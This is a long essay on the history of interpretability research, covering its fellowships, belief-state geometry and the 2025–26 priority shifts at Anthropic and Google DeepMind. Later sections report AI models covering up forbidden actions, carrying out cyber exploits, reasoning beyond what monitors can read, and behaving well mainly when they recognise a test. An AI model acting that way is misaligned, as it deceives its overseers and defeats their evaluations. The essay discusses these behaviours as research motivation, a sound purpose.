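### The quarrel over rediscovery

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, researchers from the older community found much of the work familiar. In 2023 Belinkov complained that one paper on reading and controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said particular findings were old. A popular guide also credited activation patching to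 the wrong paper.

Saphra and Wiegreffe agree with much of the complaint. They also think the newer community repeated the older one's debates, such as whether a correlation between activations and a concept has any value without a causal test.

They both come from language research and report the mechanistic side's answers only briefly, although they thank Olah and Neel Nanda for comments. In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture, its taste in research problems and its standards of evidence. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that mechanistic researchers had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialised language venues. One deterrent was the ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review, which it has since dropped.

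The criticism that the newer community cited earlier work poorly seems fair, and its different culture doesn't excuse this. But the community also added to that work. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while the Anthropic team explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "ABABA", one head finds an earlier "A" and, with help from another head, the model predicts the "B" that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this explanation an advance.

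The dispute eased partly because the label "mechanistic" became useful. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic research, and students wanted to work on it. Many researchers from the older community began to call their own work mechanistic. Each community's workshops now invite speakers from the other.

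### A fellowship for people who study natural intelligence

In 2021 Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). They wanted researchers who study brains, evolution, markets or other complex systems to apply what they knew to AI safety. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence but still uses the old name for its fellowship. Fellows spend about three months on a project, usually with a mentor from AI safety.

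In its first round, in 2022, PIBBSS accepted 20 fellows and recruited 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and the study of complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. There were also a chemist and a computational social scientist. The breakdown lists no linguists, but a 2026 call for applications includes linguistics among the relevant fields.

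The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. But the fellows produced too little that others could read, and the organisers did not teach them enough machine learning to work on current systems. The organisers also did badly at attracting legal and political theorists.

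They blamed academic incentives for part of the shortage of output, since fellows tended to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached other safety researchers sooner. A BlackboxNLP organiser would probably have advised fellows to write papers. By the third round, PIBBSS listed "publication-ready" results among its improvements.

The second round, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and everyone spent six weeks together in Prague. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, reported that fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group. The organisers had introduced written progress reports and a public symposium, and were happier with the research than in the first round. One fellow, Nischal Mainali, applied geometric methods for studying populations of neurons to language models. In the final survey, an anonymous fellow who had worked on similar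 questions wrote that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might reveal nothing useful about a network.

Money was tighter in 2024. PIBBSS took 12 fellows and moved the program to London. It also cancelled the closing retreat, which the organisers later regretted. Its funders that year included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and a fund for research on cooperative AI. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that sparse autoencoder features are not independent and that some occur together far more often than others. Six of eight mentors rated their projects' results 7 out of 10 or higher. The organisers wanted a closer-knit group, more technical help with experiments and more support after the program ended.

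By mid-2026 the PIBBSS fellowship had more than 73 alumni and was recruiting about 20 fellows for a first winter round in Cape Town.

### A neuroscientist and a physicist

PIBBSS often cites a project by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers as a success. Shai was an experimental neuroscientist at Stanford who trained rats on simple tasks and recorded activity in their visual cortex. Riechers was a theoretical physicist who earned his doctorate at the University of California, Davis, in the group of James Crutchfield, who had led the development of computational mechanics. This branch of physics grew out of chaos theory and information theory, and it concerns what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

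Shai and Riechers told their story on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, in Filan (2024), *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Shai had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier and bored colleagues with it, but never found a way to apply it to brains. ChatGPT then challenged Shai's ideas about intelligence, because a transformer lacks the feedback loops and complex cells that had seemed essential. Riechers had dismissed neural networks as unprincipled until they began to work alarmingly well.

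Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in computer science, talked to each of them about applying the theory to AI. Shai also contacted Sarah Marzen, who had worked with Crutchfield, and by late 2023 the four were discussing how to do it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from sources they had designed. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others, and then it produces a letter. State 1 produces A 85 per cent of the time and B and C 7.5 per cent of the time each. State 2 favours B in the same proportions, and state 3 favours C.

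An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can never be certain of the state. The best the observer can do is hold a probability for each state and update it after every letter. If the new letter is *x*, the rule is

new belief in state *j* = Σᵢ [old belief in state *i* × *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*)] / *P*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a source in state *i* moves to state *j* and produces *x*. Dividing by *P*(*x*), the total probability of seeing that letter, makes the new beliefs add up to one.

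Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in each of the three states and sees an A. The beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The source may change state before the next letter, so the beliefs shift to about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, then rescales. The table shows the result and some other cases.

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
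|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three numbers that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and each later letter does the same to those copies. After many letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

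Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on these letters would contain this fractal, although its training only ever asked for the next letter. Their network had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They fed it every possible sequence of letters that fitted into its ten-letter window, saved the activations *a* and calculated the correct beliefs *b* for each sequence. They then used linear regression to find a table of weights *W* and a constant *c* such that

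*b* ≈ *W a* + *c*

This is a linear probe that predicts three probabilities instead of a label. They plotted its output for the last layer and saw the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and plotted the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

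For Mess3, this striking picture is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rules above, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 + 0.66 × (belief in state 1). We can therefore calculate the beliefs from the correct next-letter probabilities, which a good model must have ready in its last layer.

Their second source separates the two. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows where a group of three starts will predict that 0 and 1 are equally likely for the second bit, whatever the first bit was, but has to remember the first bit to predict the third. This source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction.

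Here the probe failed on each layer individually and succeeded only when it read all the layers together. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information it did not need for its next prediction. Reading all the layers gives a probe more numbers to fit, so a comparison with an untrained network would make this result more convincing.

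Representational similarity analysis also compares two systems by their pairwise distances. The paper doesn't cite that literature, and perhaps someone trained in visual neuroscience would not think to. The paper's main idea comes from physics, though a neuroscientist helped bring it into AI. That borrowing is thoroughly documented, since the theory, the test processes and several of the authors came from computational mechanics.

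### The belief-state work by 2026

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network used the beliefs, and that their sources had at most five hidden states. For ordinary language, the space of possible beliefs would have far more dimensions than a residual stream, so a model would have to compress it.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers learn factored representations* that a transformer can save dimensions by representing several processes separately. They ran five small processes side by side and merged the five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. Representing beliefs about every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about each process take only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network's activations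 converged to about ten dimensions. When the processes were linked in ways that made separate beliefs inaccurate, networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

The other gap narrowed in November 2026. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied two processes that each respond to the other's output. They used a form of activation patching to replace a network's belief about one process with the belief it would have had after a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way from no effect to the ideal result. Small networks can therefore depend on these beliefs, although steering worked poorly for some of the processes the team tried. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model tracks beliefs about ordinary text in this way.

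Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue the work. The Astera Institute funds Simplex and describes it as the institute's largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Shai said in an interview with Astera that interpretability is very similar to the neuroscience he used to do (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*).

The two founders now also train others, and MATS lists them as mentors with their own stream. Shai mentored the MATS-supported project that produced *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which describes how attention carries out a restricted form of belief updating.

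### Who chooses the question?

Programs that bring people into interpretability differ in how much freedom they give them.

| Program | Who gets in | Who mentors | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | Mostly doctoral students and postdocs from fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour | AI safety researchers | Fellow and mentor together |
| MATS | People entering AI safety research | Established safety researchers | Mostly the mentor, who sets the stream's topics |
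| Anthropic Fellows | Engineers and researchers | Researchers chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic sets the priorities |
| Kempner research fellowships | Early-career scientists | Experts at Harvard | The fellow |

Anthropic started its fellowship program in early 2025. More than 200 fellows have taken part, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described how Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, improved the company's Jacobian lens. The original lens gives every word position equal weight in its average, although some positions are very noisy. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table of slopes for each cluster and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly filter out bad clusters.

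In its developers' tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Anthropic presents this as an informal, preliminary result. It is a useful advance on a question the company was already studying, as one would expect from the program's design.

Harvard's Kempner Institute studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Its research fellows receive a salary and research funds for up to three years, set their own agenda, and are encouraged to work across disciplines. *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (John, 2025) lists 11 fellows, including Greta Tuckute, who studies language in brains and neural networks and helped bring the language localizer to AI models. Another, Hadas Orgad, studies the internal causes of AI failures such as false statements. *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (John,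 2026) lists six, including Marco Fumero, who investigates why different models learn similar representations.

The institute also supports Harvard doctoral students, up to and including their fourth year. John (2026) put the total at 63 in *Kempner Institute Announces Recipients of 2026 Graduate Fellowships*, with the newest group coming from neuroscience, biology, mathematics and computer science. Many Kempner fellows do no interpretability research, so the program's size is a poor measure of its influence on the field.

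### Did fellowships change the agenda?

Most of the evidence for these programs' effects comes from the programs themselves, which need to raise money. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS said that one extra fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months and listed Simplex among its alumni's successes. The organisers of the 2022 round believed they had made a significant difference to 12 of their 20 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. But nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the program, and people who apply for such a fellowship may already be on their way into the field.

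The organisers did not publish a detailed evaluation of the 2022 projects, partly because much of the work was unfinished and its value depended on each mentor's views. They offered to discuss a fuller report privately with evaluators. The publication rate for Anthropic's program is also limited evidence of the program's effect, since a selective program admits people who might well have published anyway. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place could provide better evidence.

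A program can also influence the agenda through its choice of mentors. A forum retrospective on the winter 2023–24 round of MATS (utilistrutil, 2024) proposed fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in AI governance. Each round includes dozens of newcomers, so such a change could affect what many of them go on to study, whatever their earlier fields.

Simplex's founders, Riechers and Shai, introduced a theory that hardly anyone in interpretability was using. Their work is the best evidence that fellowships bring in new ideas, though they had begun working together before either joined a program. Riechers became a MATS scholar in early 2024, and at about the same time Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate, a longer position than a fellowship. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had encouraged them both, later served on the PIBBSS board, so PIBBSS's network may have mattered more than its formal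 programs.

The programs still seem to have helped. Riechers knew little about practical machine learning and learned much of it from people at MATS. Both founders credit PIBBSS with supporting the research and the new organisation. Riechers had been about to accept a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, but gave it up because the research was going well. Without the programs, the two might have continued more slowly in their spare time or found the money elsewhere.

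## Hiring and research priorities at AI companies

Several of the people who brought ideas from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics into interpretability now work at AI companies. Since 2025, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their priorities. The people involved and the dates support only a weak version of the claim that hiring people who study minds led these companies to ask different questions.

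### Who moved

Jack Lindsey has a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience from Columbia University. In a 2019 study, Lindsey and colleagues at Stanford trained image-recognition networks as models of the visual system. They made one early layer very narrow to imitate the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than the visual cortex has cells. Units in the narrow layer came to respond to a spot with a contrasting surround, as cells in the retina do. Units in later layers responded to edges at particular angles, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied in the visual cortex. At Anthropic, Lindsey works on explaining neural networks themselves.

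The workspace paper had two lead authors, Nicholas Sofroniew and Wes Gurnee. Sofroniew had studied how mice find their way with their whiskers, and Gurnee came from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

Andrew Lampinen took a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Stanford under James McClelland, who had helped analyse Elman's type of network in 1988. Lampinen went to DeepMind and later to Anthropic. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than transformers did. In a paper from his DeepMind years, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received some training before the test and the models had not, a difference that a psychologist may notice and others miss. After a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people had.

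Tal Linzen is a professor at New York University and also works at Google. Others on well-known interpretability papers came from further away:

| Person | Training or earlier work | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Lindsey | Theoretical neuroscience | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Sofroniew | Experimental neuroscience | Anthropic |
| Trenton Bricken | Computational neuroscience | Anthropic |
| Andrew Lampinen | Cognitive psychology | Google DeepMind, then Anthropic |
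| Tal Linzen | Linguistics | Google |
| Wes Gurnee | Operations research | Anthropic |
| Joshua Batson | Mathematics, then computational biology | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Physics | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Nelson Elhage | Software engineering | Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Mathematics | Anthropic, then Google DeepMind |

The table lists prominent people, so it can't be used to estimate what share of either team came from neuroscience. Two of the three people who led or supervised the workspace paper were neuroscientists. None of the eight people who signed the post announcing Google DeepMind's change of direction seems to have come from neuroscience or linguistics. At least four of them studied mathematics (Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Callum McDougall), and two more, Josh Engels and Lewis Smith, did graduate research in computer science or machine learning.

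### Anthropic's new priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly wanted to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that this had changed substantially over the past year. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun studying what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. For example, a researcher could describe a refusal as the effect of certain attention heads, or as the result of the model judging a request dangerous. The second description leaves out most of the mechanism but may be more useful to someone investigating an incident.

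One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may stop being enough to catch problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

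Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have actually misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation drove its decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Investigators could hardly tell motivated reasoning from an honest mistake by looking only at what the model did.

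The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour, which requires some understanding of how the model generalises what it learns.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

A year earlier, on December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar move: the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and turned to problems it considered urgent for making advanced AI safe. Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

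The post's main example is, as it happens, the work of Lindsey's team. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Lindsey's team looked for a direction in the activations that stood for this awareness and subtracted it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

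*v* = *h*(prompt that looks like a test) − *h*(prompt that does not)

*h*new = *h* − *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. If the two prompts give activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0), and subtracting it once from a new activation of (4, 5) leaves (2, 5). (These numbers are invented.) With the direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

A single pair of contrasting prompts produced the best direction. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions. Linguists would recognise the paired design, but there is no evidence that anyone took it from them. The DeepMind team acknowledges that in experiments of this kind, altering a model's activations may cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Researchers therefore have to show that the model's behaviour changed because it no longer noticed the test.

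Google DeepMind drew a general procedure from such cases. A project should have a distant goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and a "proxy task" that researchers can use to measure progress towards that goal on today's models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model. They may follow their curiosity for about two weeks before looking for a task that would check the result.

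The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was the main argument for this. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged new versions by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a given reconstruction error related to the usefulness of the features. After six months, the team felt it had learned little about whether the features were useful. It learned much more from practical tasks, such as the disappointing attempt to detect harmful requests.

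Proxy tasks can also mislead. In the post's own example, a lie detector that only picks up thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss strategic deception. The approach also suits people who already know which problem they want to solve. It might have ruled out some of the older work that made the current tools possible, though the allowance for curiosity is meant to prevent that.

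The team expressed its disappointment more openly than Lindsey had in the announcement. It cited the autoencoders' errors, self-repair (the Hydra effect), and the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps. But it did not rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time, and called that approach one bet among several.

### Work on full decomposition continues

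Anthropic has also continued the older programme of trying to read a network as one reads a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) addresses one obstacle, which is that features in superposition interfere with one another, so the weights contain apparent links that serve no purpose in the model. Anthropic had earlier found many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each link by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. If researchers could remove the useless links, the remaining network might be much simpler to read.

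Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a more radical challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field gave up on individual units for the wrong reason. His example is the InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars from *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. He now thinks the unit responds to a V shape found in both. He blames the confusing units in the network's last layer on faults in its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret.

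If he is right, sparse autoencoders were designed to solve a problem that hardly existed, and both companies scaled back their ambitions too early. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a description that fits a unit's strongest responses may not explain how later layers use that unit's output. Reactions differed widely, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Some researchers called the essay the most important work of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the interchange-intervention papers, considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models.

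### Did hiring change the agenda?

Lindsey's career counts against the idea that hiring neuroscientists led Anthropic away from decomposing models into features. He is a neuroscientist, and he co-wrote the 2024 paper on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet before he announced the move away from decomposition. Bricken also came from neuroscience and was a lead author of the paper that made sparse autoencoders popular. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recorded from cells in the retina for a doctorate in biophysics. Neuroscientists were therefore present and influential while the company pursued the old agenda, and one of that agenda's central ideas came from the theory of vision. Borrowing from neuroscience did not depend on hiring neuroscientists either, since Chris Olah, who has no university degree, was doing it in 2020.

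At Google DeepMind, a team made up largely of mathematicians and computer scientists changed course in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams are closely connected. Nanda used to work at Anthropic, and Lindsey, Batson, Nanda and Conmy all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared before either announcement. Nanda too drew on the Sonnet 4.5 audit when he explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). A neuroscientist's team may therefore have influenced DeepMind, though through a simple subtraction that did not obviously come from neuroscience.

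More capable models are probably the best explanation for the timing. They affected both companies at about the same time and showed behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested. Some of the older methods were also harder to apply to them. Safety needs followed from these changes. The shift was already under way in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 gave Anthropic good reason to continue it.

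Disappointing results clearly influenced research priorities at DeepMind, because the company said so. Their influence at Anthropic is harder to judge. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about what safety work now requires, but his team knew about the same results, and its own audit had shown how much a simple method could achieve. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, since researchers rarely write that they chose a topic because of what they studied at university, even when it is true.

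Funding could encourage either quick results or a full solution. Amodei's argument that the field should try to succeed at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful favours quick results but also justifies spending on a full solution. Companies still seem willing to fund the more ambitious work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* described talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, in which OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. None of this shows that funders caused either change.

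Hiring more clearly affected which questions researchers chose within the new agenda. Safety needs explain why Anthropic wanted to read a model's unspoken thoughts, but not why it tested them against a theory of human consciousness. The team that ran this test had two neuroscientists among its leaders, while Nanda took no strong view of the comparison with the brain. The interest in several levels of abstraction may also come from neuroscience, since it resembles Marr's three levels, but philosophers and software engineers think in levels too. The evidence for Linzen's influence is weaker still, because nothing public connects his post at Google with the DeepMind team's decision.

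### The view from neuroscience

Some neuroscientists think neuroscience and AI have been growing apart even as individuals move between them. David Sussillo has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and holds a post at Stanford. He discussed this divergence with the magazine The Transmitter in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). According to the piece, AI may help neuroscience in the near future, and neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long run.

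Sussillo's own research belongs to a time when the distance was smaller. In 2013 he and Omri Barak published a way to find out how a trained recurrent network works. If *F* is the rule that turns one hidden state into the next, they looked for states that hardly change, by minimising

*q*(*h*) = ½ ‖*F*(*h*) − *h*‖²

At a true fixed point, *q* is zero. Near such a point, the network behaves almost linearly, and the Jacobian, the same kind of table of slopes that the J-lens uses, shows how a small push changes over time. In a direction with a slope of 0.5, a push of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and eventually fades away. If the slope is 1, the push stays the same size and so acts as a memory.

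In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks that had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The nearly fixed points lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the network's state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, so its position was in effect a running score. Few interpretability results are as complete, but the method needs a state that the network updates by the same rule at every word. Transformers have no such state, which may be one reason language-model researchers have made little use of the method.

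Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra tried to measure the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI by analysing citations. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and growing but narrow. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Interpretability fits this pattern fairly well, since sparse coding, the global workspace and lesion studies are all decades old. However, citations do not record the knowledge and habits that people bring to a new job, such as what Lampinen knew about testing people.

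Neuroscientists have called for more exchange between neuroscience and AI, though their reasons have changed. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argued for investment in neuroscience to speed up progress in AI. Their co-authors included Sussillo, Bruno Olshausen, known for his work on sparse coding, and Konrad Kording, who had helped test neuroscience methods on a microprocessor running *Donkey Kong*. Two years later, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argued that neuroscience could help make AI safer, and preferred ideas that would not greatly increase AI's capabilities.

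Their roadmap has seven proposals. One is to build "digital twins" of sensory systems, models that respond to images as an animal's brain does, and to copy whatever makes those systems hard to fool. Others are to train AI on brain recordings or to try to work out what goals guide the brain's learning. Only one concerns interpretability. Under that proposal, researchers would use neuroscience methods to study AI systems, then use the improved methods to study the brain.

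Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals are at an early stage, and they expect detailed simulations of whole brains to take many more years. That timeline doesn't suit a company team that wants results within 18 months. The interpretability proposal fits such a schedule most easily, because a neuroscientist who joins an AI company can start studying the model immediately, without new brain data. Mineault and colleagues came from universities, research institutes and a foundation, not from AI companies, and they addressed the roadmap partly to funders. They were arguing for more transfer from neuroscience to AI because they wanted it to happen, so the roadmap isn't evidence that AI companies were interested.

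Work that applies AI methods to neuroscience has begun to attract its own funding. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on large networks that learn to predict brain activity. Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's first author, and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton have debated whether a network that predicts the brain well would also help to explain it. If nobody understood how the network made its predictions, neuroscientists would have a second system to explain besides the brain, though they could record and alter every unit in it.
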